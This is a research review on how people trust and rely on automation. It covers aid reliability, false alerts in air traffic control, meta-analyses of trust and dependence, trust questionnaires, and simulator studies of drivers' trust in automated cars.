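Letting people change an algorithm's output makes them more willing to use it. In a 2018 study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict students' scores on a mathematics test, using either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. About a third chose the algorithm when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them a little. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seem to have wanted only a little control. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because the limits on their changes kept them close to the algorithm's better forecasts.

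The benefit depended on the algorithm being better than the people using it. Being able to adjust a worse algorithm could have persuaded them to use it when they should have rejected it. Watching for mistakes also took no effort in these tasks, whereas a driver who can correct the steering at any time must keep paying attention to do so in time.

### When an aid is worse than no aid

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007 how reliable an aid must be to help. They combined 35 results from 20 studies of diagnostic automation, such as alarms and target detectors, and fitted a line relating the aid's reliability to people's performance. The line crossed unaided performance at about 70% reliability. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it.

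Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even if they would do better by ignoring it. One reason is workload. In the 2007 analysis, reliability affected performance more strongly when people were busy, which suggests that they relied on the aid to save effort for other tasks. For example, a person might be right 80% of the time alone while the aid is right 65% of the time. Accepting the aid's answers would lower accuracy on this task by 15 percentage points, but this may be sensible if not having to check them lets the person gain more than that on another task.

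People may also fail to notice the errors. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) discuss operators' apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognized source of bad outcomes in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* If a driver has come to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety, no alarm will prompt them to look up when the system misses a danger.

The 70% figure is an average over particular experiments and would be a poor standard for cars. If danger occurs in 1 of 1,000 situations, an alarm that never sounds is right 99.9% of the time but useless. The alarm in the opening example is 99% reliable, but 91% of its warnings are false. The kind of error also matters. In the gauge experiment, both faulty aids were 60% reliable, but only the one with false alarms made students significantly worse at detecting failures than with no aid.

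People also benefit less than they could from good aids. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave people aids that were right 93% of the time and compared their performance with seven statistical models of how people might combine an aid's judgements with their own. People performed worse than the ideal model. Someone who is right less often than an aid can match it by accepting every answer, so overruling it helps only if the person can tell when it is wrong.

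### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work with alerts that are often false, and a wrong response could lead to a collision. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined aircraft tracks and controllers' actions surrounding 495 alerts that warned of aircraft coming too close together. They found 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58%.

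Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them any later. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic and seem to have treated the alert as a backup. When a conflict was harder to picture, they relied more on the absence of an alert but responded less when one sounded.

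The comparison between centres is weaker than the number of alerts suggests. According to Wickens and colleagues' conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the data came from only five centres, which may have differed in their traffic and staff as well as in their false alerts. The study also measured controllers' responses, not their trust in the system. Controllers may have distrusted the system but still acted on its true alerts because their job required it.

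Other counts of unhelpful alerts are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en route aircraft were nuisances. They based the estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the estimates can't be used to judge whether controllers wrongly ignored true alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the ones they didn't respond to were very brief. In West African upper airspace, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) found that 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months were false. At that rate, controllers get almost no practice in responding to true alerts.

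The air-traffic results suggest that false alarms do less harm when a trained person can judge the danger directly. A driver who is watching the road may be in a similar position, and may brake before the collision warning sounds. A distracted driver needs the warning more but has less information for judging whether it is true.

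## Pooled studies: do people who trust automation more use it more?

The laboratory experiments differ in how strongly they found trust and reliance to be correlated, and many of them had few participants. Pooling their results reduces the influence of chance. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and what Lee and See call reliance, which they call "dependence". They found that the correlation across people was quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

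### The correlation across people

An earlier version of the review is the first chapter of Patton's 2023 dissertation. Patton found 14 published articles that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence through behaviour, such as switching automation on or following its advice. The correlation between trust and dependence averaged 0.15 and ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. At 0.15, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence.

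If trust and use both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.15 means that about 55 of every 100 people with above-average trust also use the automation more than average. The number would be 50 if trust and use were unrelated, and 75 if the correlation were 0.71.

Patton lists 25 correlations with three types of behaviour, taken from ten articles. The averages in this table give each correlation equal weight.

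| Behaviour, as Patton classifies it | Number of correlations | Lowest and highest | Average | People per correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on an alert or recommendation | 10 | −0.22 and 0.45 | 0.13 | 58 to 360 |
| Relying on the automation when it signals no problem | 9 | 0.11 and 0.47 | 0.21 | 25 to 100 |
| Using the automation | 6 | −0.23 and 0.71 | 0.07 | 6 to 23 |

Wolf's claim is about use, which has the lowest average correlation with trust and by far the least data. Muir and Moray's dairy experiments supply two of the six correlations for use, 0.71 and −0.16, each from six people. With so few people, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.97.

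Lee and Moray's 1992 research provides three more, all between −0.17 and −0.23. Operators' lasting preferences for manual or automatic control can hide the effect of trust when researchers compare people. Lee and Moray's equations account for these preferences.

The overall average depends heavily on a 2020 article by Chien and colleagues, which supplies five of the 25 correlations and half of the total sample. Weighted by sample size, the correlations average about 0.16, or 0.10 without that article. Missing results may also have raised the average slightly. Patton notes that Wiczorek and Meyer reported a significant correlation of 0.31 in 2019 but gave no figure for a second, nonsignificant one.

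Wickens and others have since found correlations far above 0.15. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a simulated ship with an aid that recommended which way to turn to avoid a collision. Trust correlated with following the aid's advice at 0.45 among 72 students in the first experiment, a result already included in Patton's list. In the second, with 56 students, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.67 in two groups. The researchers still call these values relatively low because most of the variation in behaviour remains unexplained.

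Part of the explanation may be that the students rated their trust at the end, when they knew how often they had followed the advice. The question was also closely related to the behaviour, because it asked whether they trusted the system "to give accurate advice", while many trust questionnaires ask about a system in general.

### What happens when reliability changes

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance. Trust and reliance can therefore rise together from one condition to the next, even if the more trusting people in each condition rely on the automation no more than anyone else. The table illustrates this with invented figures for three drivers who try two versions of a lane-centring system.

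| Driver | Trust in the 70% reliable version | Time in use | Trust in the 90% reliable version | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 45% | 70 | 60% |
| B | 50 | 60% | 80 | 75% |
| C | 60 | 45% | 90 | 60% |

With the better version, every driver's trust rises by 30 points and their use by 15 percentage points. Yet within each version, the correlation between trust and use is zero. Driver C trusts the system most and driver A trusts it least, but they use it equally. Driver B uses it more than both, perhaps because of a long commute. A researcher who combined all six pairs of figures would get a correlation of 0.64 and might wrongly conclude that trusting drivers use the system more than wary ones.

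Even the rise in use from one version to the other may not be due to trust. If the worse version keeps switching itself off, drivers will use it less whatever they think of it. Patton cites three articles, from 2015, 2017 and 2020, in which trust statistically explained part of the link between reliability and dependence. This would be expected if reliability raises trust and trust raises dependence. But the experimenters varied reliability, not trust, so something else that changes with reliability, such as how useful the system seems, could produce the same pattern.

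Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) analysed data from 80 people who judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares. Participants gave an answer, saw an aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

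Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and the ratings did not change significantly in either group. But when participants disagreed with the aid, those in one group tended to switch to its answer more often as the trials went on, and those in the other group less often. The difference between these two trends was significant, although neither trend was significant alone.

People may have followed a reliable aid more often than a poor one without forming any opinion of the aid. A poor aid contradicts many correct answers, and people are probably surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones. If they change an answer only when they feel unsure, they will switch less often with a poor aid.

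Trust itself depends on many things besides reliability. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) pooled 164 pairwise effects from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. The pairwise effects compare trust between two groups or conditions, and the average difference was 0.48 standard deviations, so a typical person in the more trusting group trusted the automation more than about 68% of people in the other group.

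Features of the automation and features of the people using it produced similar differences in trust, of 0.53 and 0.49 standard deviations. However, features of the automation correlated with trust at 0.41, and features of people at only 0.16. Each of these averages combines very different influences, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. There were too few results to calculate the influence of the environment. The analysis covers influences on trust and does not test how trust affects use.

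In the experiment reported in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), the automation's reliability and each participant's general tendency to trust both predicted how the participant rated their trust in the automation after 40 trials.

### Testing "only if" with correlations

The low average correlation is strong evidence against using a general trust score to predict who will use a system. It is weaker evidence against Wolf's claim that people use automation only if they trust it, because trust can be necessary for use even when the two are uncorrelated.

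Suppose drivers need a trust score of at least 40 to use a system, and everyone in a study scores between 50 and 90. Some use it daily because they drive on motorways, while others hardly use it because they drive in town. The correlation between trust and use could then be zero, even though trust is necessary for use. Researchers looking for people who use a system despite trusting it too little would need to decide beforehand how much trust is enough, and Wolf does not give an amount.

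The amount also differs from person to person if, as Lee and Moray proposed, people weigh trust against self-confidence. Suppose that use depends entirely on the difference between trust and self-confidence, and that both vary equally from person to person. If the correlation between trust and self-confidence is *r*, trust will correlate with use at

√[(1 − *r*)/2]

When trust and self-confidence are unrelated, this gives a correlation of 0.71 between trust and use. Among the engineering students who ran the simulated dairy, trust and self-confidence correlated at 0.59, which lowers the figure to 0.45. Trust could therefore matter in every driver's decision and still be only moderately correlated with use. A correlation of 0.15 is lower still, so other influences or faults in measurement would have to explain the difference.

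The pooled results bear more directly on Wolf's advice to generate trust. If a carmaker improves a system and trust ratings jump, use will probably rise by less. Comparisons between people cannot show what would happen if the carmaker raised trust by advertising, without improving the system.

### Trust and attention

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that had recorded where people looked. People who put more trust in the automation's performance looked less often at the task it was handling. The researchers found no such link for trust based on how the automation worked or why its designers had built it.

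Patton's dissertation also contains four correlations between trust and monitoring, which average −0.14. One comes from a 2012 experiment in which people had to choose to open extra information, which takes more effort than a glance. Without it, the average is −0.31, which is twice the size of the correlation between trust and dependence and would mean that trust accounts for nearly 10% of the variation in monitoring. But the three remaining correlations come from only 41 people, 35 of them in a study of automated driving.

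Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, and researchers can record it without interrupting anyone. But people also look away because they are busy. Patton describes a 2018 study by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people looked less at the automated task as their workload rose, while their trust in the automation fell. A researcher with only the eye-tracking data might have concluded that their trust had risen.

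### How questionnaires measure trust

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most widely used questionnaire. They asked people which words they associated with trust and distrust, grouped the answers statistically and wrote 12 statements from the groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. Some express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive, and others express trust, for example that it is dependable.

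Moritz Körber's 2018 questionnaire has 19 statements in six groups. Three groups cover how competent the system is, how understandable it is and what its developers intended, which correspond roughly to Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. The others cover familiarity, a person's general tendency to trust and trust in the particular system. Unlike a total score on the 2000 questionnaire, Körber's questionnaire can therefore help explain why a driver distrusts a car.

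Many researchers measure trust with just one question. Holland and colleagues, for example, asked participants how far they agreed that they could trust the detection system. A single question is quick enough to repeat during a task, but its answers vary more from one occasion to the next than scores based on several questions, and researchers can't tell from it why a rating is low.

In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) examined 173 experiments published up to June 2021 and identified 62 trust questionnaires. The 2000 questionnaire appeared in about 22% of the experiments. In about a third, the researchers wrote their own, often borrowing questions from existing questionnaires. Almost a quarter of the 62 questionnaires came with no evidence that they measured anything consistently or correctly, and another quarter came only with a statistic showing how consistently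 people answered the questions.

Consistent answers alone are weak evidence that a questionnaire measures trust. If a questionnaire asked five times, in slightly different words, whether a car was comfortable, the answers would be very consistent without measuring trust. Razin and Feigh point out that similar wording can inflate the usual consistency statistic.

They nevertheless conclude that the better questionnaires are converging. They found ten factors, such as faith in technology, that recur under different names, and argue that these belong to a common psychological model. This is good news for researchers who choose a well-tested questionnaire. But two questionnaires may still give different results, because one may cover only a few of the ten factors, and a questionnaire written for a single experiment may not fit the model at all.

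In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared two established questionnaires, the 2000 questionnaire and one by Chancey and colleagues, and found that they measured different things. Researchers may also change a questionnaire from one study to the next. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examined how researchers use the 2000 questionnaire, warns that altering parts of a tested questionnaire can easily undermine it. An average correlation across many studies may therefore combine several kinds of trust, only some of which affect use.

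### How a real link can look weak

The wording of trust questions can weaken the correlation between trust and use if the questions concern something other than the behaviour. A driver may think a carmaker is dishonest but still find its lane centring excellent and use it every day. This driver will get a low trust score if the questions are about deception. Questions about how well the car steers on motorways would probably predict use better.

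The timing of the trust rating can even reverse the relationship between trust and use. Suppose one driver starts an hour's journey with the steering system on, sees it fail after 50 minutes and switches it off. At the end, this driver rates their trust in the system at 2 out of 10. Another driver starts out wary, switches the system on for the last ten minutes and rates their trust at 8. Both drivers used the system when they trusted it and not otherwise, but the one who used it for 50 minutes reports less trust than the one who used it for ten. Repeated ratings would avoid this problem, though they interrupt the task and may make people think about trust more than they normally would.

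The correlation will also be low if a study's participants have similar levels of trust. If trust correlates with use at 0.5 in the population, but the participants vary half as much in trust as the population does, the expected correlation in the study is about 0.28. Students on the same course who all see the same automation fail in the same way may well trust it to a similar degree. Including people who would refuse to try the system would probably strengthen the correlation.

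Random measurement error also weakens correlations. If 70% of the variation in trust scores and 60% of the variation in recorded use reflect real differences between people, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.32. For it to appear as 0.15, both measures would have to be very poor, with shares of about 30% each. Measurement error alone is therefore unlikely to hide a strong link, but together with similar participants and badly matched questions it could hide a moderate one.

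### When the measure of trust is the behaviour itself

Some methods instead make trust and reliance look more closely linked than they are. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), participants rated their trust in the automation and then how far they had relied on it. The typical reliance rating rose steadily with the trust rating. Because both ratings came from the same people at the same time, part of the agreement may reflect a wish to sound consistent. People may also remember relying on a system more than they did.

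Other researchers treat reliance as a sign of trust. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of risk and automation failures, notes that reliance is sometimes called "trust behavior". It explains that relying on conditional automation in a car means having the system switched on and paying less attention to the driving. But drivers who don't trust the system much might still do both because they are tired or want to answer an email.

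The same problem affects research on whether people trust systems as much as the systems deserve. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two concepts are different. Studies have measured both by counting how often people follow an AI system's predictions. In a typical test, researchers vary how trustworthy the system is and see whether people's reliance on it changes accordingly.

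In the experiment with the blue and orange squares, reliance tended to follow the aid's reliability, but trust ratings hardly changed. A researcher who had recorded only behaviour might have wrongly reported that trust was well calibrated.

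## Driving experiments: what raises and lowers drivers' trust

Researchers can try to change how much drivers trust a car without changing how it drives, for example by changing what drivers read about it. They can also give drivers more practice or make the car fail. Most experiments of both kinds use driving simulators.

### What drivers learn before they drive

In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested how a system's description affects drivers' trust. They chose 51 people from 396 applicants and split them into three similar groups of 17. Each group read a different description of adaptive cruise control. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one warned of extra problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using the same system.

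Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that trust rose steadily in the correctly informed group. It also rose, from a lower starting level, among the drivers who had read the false warnings, but it fell throughout among those who had read the flattering account. All three groups met the same limits of the system, so drivers lost trust because a limit surprised them rather than because they met one.

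Beggiato and Krems also tracked the drivers' mental models, meaning their understanding of how the system works and what it will do. As the drivers used the system, the other two groups' models became more like that of the correctly informed group. But drivers tended to forget problems they had read about and never encountered. This is harmless when the problem is imaginary, but a driver might also forget a real problem that comes up only once every few years.

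During each drive, participants also worked on a visual task. Beggiato used how fast they worked as a sign of how aware they were of the situation, because a driver who expects trouble should leave such a task alone for a while. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task when the system might be about to reach a limit. Drivers who had read the flattering account began to do so only after they had experienced the problem once. On later drives, these drivers trusted the system less than at first but used it more sensibly. That is an improvement for anyone who starts with too much trust, although a carmaker that looked only at the trust ratings would see a failure.

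In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues studied how trust develops on real roads. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust followed the power law of learning, in which most of the change comes early. In a simple version of this law, the distance from the final level is inversely proportional to the number of drives, so it falls to half of its first-drive value after the second drive, a fifth after the fifth and a tenth after the tenth. The drivers' trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km. Since all of them had read the manual, the study cannot show whether trust would have grown as smoothly without it.

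An introduction can also affect safety. In a study published in 2018, Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler gave 40 people one of two introductions to a simulated car with conditional automation (Level 3). One introduction promoted trust and the other lowered it, but the automation was the same for everyone. On a 17-minute motorway drive, participants met two harmless situations in which they could take over and one in which they had to take over to avoid a collision. Between these situations they had another task to look at.

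The people who received the trust-promoting version reported more trust, and looked less at the road and more at the other task. In the critical situation, they took control 1.15 seconds later on average. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 38 metres in that time. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. If the groups were of equal size, chance alone would produce such an uneven result about 2% of the time.

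This is some of the best evidence that trust affects reliance, and it counts against raising trust for its own sake. But it doesn't prove that trust itself changed the drivers' behavior. The introduction may have changed how likely they thought it was that they would have to step in, and a person can act on such an estimate without feeling much trust or distrust. According to the study's abstract, the group with promoted trust also had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the car in the two harmless situations, which is puzzling because one would expect people who trust a car more to overrule it less. If the comparison isn't reversed in the abstract, these drivers watched the car less but interfered with it more.

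In *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, Kraus, Forster and colleagues introduced 519 people online to a conditionally automated car. They varied how reliable the car was said to be and whether its brand had a poor, average or good reputation, and both affected trust. People can reasonably consider a brand's reputation, since it is some evidence of quality, but a company known for excellent engines may have written mediocre steering software.

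### Practice, takeovers and failures

Wolf's chapter cites a 2007 simulator study in which Kazi and colleagues varied the reliability of adaptive cruise control and tracked drivers' trust over several days. Trust in the reliable system grew, but not in proportion to its reliability. Growing trust in a good system therefore does not prove that drivers' trust is well calibrated, because trust can rise and still be well below the level that the system's reliability warrants.

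In 2012, Koustanaï and colleagues varied how much experience drivers had with a collision-warning system. The most experienced group had no accidents in the simulator and reacted more appropriately in critical situations than less experienced drivers. More experienced drivers also expressed more trust, though they did not find the system more acceptable. Practice may have improved their trust and their driving separately, so the study does not show that they drove better because they trusted the warnings.

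Wolf also cites Stanton and Young (2005) and Rajaonah and colleagues (2008), who found no significant change in trust with repeated use of adaptive cruise control. Stanton and Young mainly compared driving with and without the system, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of practice. Wolf suggests that the conflicting results may come from differences in drivers' earlier mental models. The experiment with three descriptions fits this explanation, since the same three drives raised trust in two groups and lowered it in the third. A study that mixed such drivers could find no change on average even if nearly everyone's trust had changed.

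Takeover requests are part of conditional automation, and drivers using adaptive cruise control do not face them in the same form. Christian Gold and colleagues (2015) asked 72 younger and older drivers about their trust before and after they experienced several takeovers in a simulator. The drivers reported more trust afterwards, but this comparison cannot show whether trust dropped at each takeover and then recovered.

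Johannes Kraus, David Scholz and colleagues found drops in trust in two simulator experiments at Ulm University, published in 2019. In the first, 31 people rode in a Level 3 car that overtook other vehicles by itself while they played Tetris on a tablet. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each manoeuvre. A takeover request early in the drive lowered the average from 5.5 to 5.3, and it returned to 5.5 after the next manoeuvre.

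Later, the car malfunctioned for half the participants. It gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. In the second experiment, with 47 people, the researchers told some participants beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and let them experience such a stop during practice. The table shows average trust in the groups that experienced a malfunction and, for comparison, in one group that did not.

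| Group | Before | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, malfunction without explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, malfunction with explanation | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell by about half a point and recovered within one manoeuvre. With an explanation it hardly fell at all, and the explanation did not significantly lower trust at the start. This agrees with Beggiato's finding about surprise. The evidence for the explanation's effect is weaker than it appears in the table, because the two malfunction groups in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested each group's fall separately instead of testing whether the falls differed. They also combined the explanation with practice, so either could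 have accounted for the smaller fall.

It is good for trust to recover quickly after a failure only if the original trust was justified. By the end of the automated drive in the first experiment, people who had seen the car fail in one of seven manoeuvres rated their trust at 5.99, compared with 5.72 for those who had seen no failure. The difference is not significant, but people whose trust closely followed reliability should have given the faulty car a lower rating. Their ratings could be defended on the grounds that they saw the car deal with its own failure safely, which is accurate and reassuring evidence about the car.

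Repeated takeovers may lower trust for longer. After another takeover request near the end of the first experiment, average trust fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then to 5.3, even though the car had resumed driving. Kraus and colleagues used a slightly longer questionnaire for the last rating, which may explain part of the final fall. They stopped measuring then, so trust may have recovered later.

Other failures lowered trust more sharply. *How Can I Trust You?* reports a 2025 experiment in which 40 people watched online videos while riding in a simulated Level 3 car that twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about 31% after a failure early in the drive and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected the late failure to reduce trust less, because drivers would understand the system better by then. In the group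 with the early failures, trust began to recover within ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and the rise lasted longer than the fall.

Drivers also respond to failures that do not affect the steering. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) exposed 38 drivers of a simulated Level 3 car to two faults in its screens. One was the silent disappearance of the turn signals from the displays, and the other was a ransomware attack, in which criminals block a computer and demand money. Drivers took over and abandoned their other task more often after the attack than after the silent fault. After taking over, they kept to their lane less well than the automation had, so a driver who loses trust in a car that can still steer may make the journey less safe by taking over.

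People's stated trust can adjust faster than their behaviour. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) first led some of their 42 participants to overtrust a system and others to undertrust it. Everyone then watched 30 videos of takeover scenarios in which the system was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Both groups quickly adjusted their trust ratings to match the system's accuracy, but their behaviour still depended on whether they had first been led to overtrust or undertrust it. If a carmaker corrected an exaggerated claim, drivers' survey answers might therefore improve before their habits did.

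Over several days, a system that sometimes reaches its limits may keep drivers more alert than one that seems flawless. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people commute through a simulated city in a partially automated (Level 2) car. Each person made five 25-minute drives, a day or two apart. In one experiment, the system handled everything on the normal route. In the other, it sometimes reached a limit, gave a warning and switched off four seconds later. Drivers who experienced these limits had better-calibrated trust, watched the road more consistently and intervened better.

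A camera system also warned drivers if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within half a minute. Nkusi and colleagues nevertheless describe the drivers' responses to unannounced failures as alarming. At 50 km/h a car covers about 69 metres in five seconds, so a driver could miss a pedestrian without triggering a warning. The two conditions came from separate experiments with different people, so the benefit of encountering the system's limits is less certain than it would be with random assignment.

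### A name, a voice and shared goals

Designers can also raise trust in a car without changing how it drives. In 2014, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley tested this with 100 people in a simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest rode in one that drove the same way but had a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. People reported more trust in Iris than in the nameless automated car. They also blamed Iris less when another vehicle later caused an unavoidable crash.

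The name and voice did not improve the driving, so whether the extra trust was warranted depends on how well the car already drove. The experiment also did not test the link between trust and use, because participants did not decide whether to let the car drive.

Frank Verberne, Jaap Ham and Cees Midden (2012) studied whether the goals a system is designed for affect how much people trust it. They gave 57 people descriptions of adaptive cruise controls whose goals either matched their own driving goals or did not. For example, a driver who cares most about saving fuel might read about a system designed to save fuel or one designed for speed. People judged the systems with matching goals more trustworthy and more acceptable. When a system took over part of the driving, they also preferred it to provide information.

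The higher rating may be correct, even though the descriptions did not promise better sensors or braking. Trust in Lee and See's sense concerns a person's own goals, and a system built to save fuel is more useful to someone who wants to save fuel. But the driver would be mistaken to conclude that the system was also better at spotting a stationary lorry. In Lee and See's terms, this would be a failure of functional specificity.

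The experiment by Waytz and colleagues is more relevant to real cars, because participants experienced the automated driving, whereas Verberne and colleagues asked participants to rate written descriptions of systems. Such ratings are closer to the answers in Wolf's survey than to trust developed while using a car, where several hours of experiencing how the system brakes may matter more than a sentence about its aims.

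### Where trusting drivers look

Drivers' eye movements may also reveal how much they trust a car. Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues (2016) tracked the gaze of 35 people as they worked on a visual task in a simulated, highly automated car. People who trusted the automation more checked on it less often. Those whose trust grew during the session also checked less as it went on. This second result is more persuasive because a lasting trait, such as general anxiety, cannot explain changes within the same person.

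In their takeover experiment, however, Gold and colleagues could not confirm that horizontal eye movements measured trust. Of the studies reviewed in *How Can I Trust You?*, several found a correlation between trust and monitoring and others found none. The same 2025 experiment compared trust, takeovers and gaze on two drives before the drive with the swerves. On the riskier drive, there was heavy rain, the car drifted slightly towards the lane markings four times, and participants believed that part of their pay depended on their performance.

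| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

All three measures changed in the direction that Wolf's claim predicts. But the drifting was a visible flaw in the car's driving, so people may have been reacting to a worse system rather than to greater danger. They may also have looked up because of the rain, whether or not they trusted the car.

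Drivers watched the road more as soon as the car swerved, but they quickly returned to the video while their trust ratings were still recovering. The researchers could not tell whether attention really recovers faster than trust or whether their measurements missed a gradual change in attention.

How much people look away from the road also depends on whether they have something else to look at. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator without giving them another task. Time spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving. Under automation, participants looked about 1.6 times as much at a tablet that showed what the system was doing, and a third as much at the speedometer. Even if they trusted the car a great deal, the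 time they spent looking outside would not have shown it.

Research on public roads has produced different results. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, observed 30 people in a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person does some or all of the automation's work. While the car appeared to be fully responsible for driving, participants looked at the road less and took longer glances away from it than in manual driving. Cai and colleagues cite Pipkorn's research as finding that 41.2% of gaze was on the road during automated driving, compared with 75.4% during manual driving. After a takeover request, people looked first towards the instruments, so for a moment even fewer of them were watching the road ahead.

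Unlike drivers of a partially automated car, participants did not have to supervise the car, so the 41% figure is not evidence of overtrust.

In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) recorded heart rate and facial expressions as well as gaze from 31 people during two simulated journeys in a fully self-driving car. Participants rated their trust after events such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and the researchers trained machine-learning models to estimate these ratings from the recordings. Such a model could help a car detect a passenger's unease without the passenger having to report it. But facial expressions can also change for reasons unrelated to trust, such as the sad podcast included in one of the journeys.

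Even an accurate estimate of trust might be a poor guide to what a driver will do in an emergency. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared 26 drivers, some of them users of the system and some not. The drivers' trust did not affect their reaction when the cruise control failed, but the users' mental model of it did. A sample of 26 is too small to rule out a moderate effect of trust. Still, the result makes sense, because a wary driver can't tell when to expect trouble without knowing the system's limits.

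### What experiments without real danger leave out

A driver in a simulator, like a student in the simulated dairy, is in no real danger. Researchers try to make up for this with money. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers told participants that half their payment depended on how they drove in the high-risk condition, but later paid everyone in full. Kraus and colleagues offered a prize for a high Tetris score and set the score to zero after an accident. However, people may be far more willing to risk losing a fee or a prize than to risk an injury.

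The numbers from such experiments therefore cannot be applied directly to real roads. Six collisions among 40 people, for example, is not a reliable guide to how often drivers would crash after reading a glowing brochure. The difference between the two groups is more informative, since both faced the same artificial conditions, but it could be smaller on a real motorway, where fear might make even drivers who had read the brochure look up from their phones.

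Recovery after a failure is even harder to judge. In the Ulm experiment, trust returned within minutes of a malfunction that ended with the car parked safely at the roadside. A family that had nearly hit a lorry might never switch the system on again, but researchers could not ethically stage a near miss to find out. As in the dairy experiment, failures also came much closer together than they would in daily use.

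The most serious gap in the evidence on Wolf's claim is that participants could seldom freely choose whether to use the automation. Nkusi and colleagues asked drivers to keep the system on as much as possible and to switch it off only if they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. In most of the other experiments, using the automation was also part of the task. The experiments can show that trusting drivers watch less and take over later, but they provide hardly any evidence on whether distrust makes people leave a useful system off.

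Experiments in real cars restore some of the danger. In the 2023 study *Do you trust me?*, people spent a couple of hours on public roads in an apparently automated car, which later made a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a hazard. Most of them did not intervene. The researchers concluded that these drivers trusted the system, but had not asked them whether they did. Although earlier research does link inaction to trust, drivers may also fail to intervene because they freeze when startled or notice the hazard only when the manoeuvre is nearly over.

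People in such a study may also trust the researchers to keep them safe, whatever they think of the car. They were also partly trusting a person, because the test vehicle's cruise control managed the speed while an experimenter, sitting in view on the back seat, secretly steered. Participants who let the car swerve without grabbing the wheel may have judged its steering correctly, but they would have been wrong to expect the same from a system that had to steer by itself.

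## Driving experiments: helping drivers judge when to rely on the car

A flattering description or a pleasant voice can make drivers trust a car more on every road, including roads where it drives badly. Helping drivers judge when to rely on the car is harder, because the design must lead them to rely on it more where it drives well and less where it drives badly.

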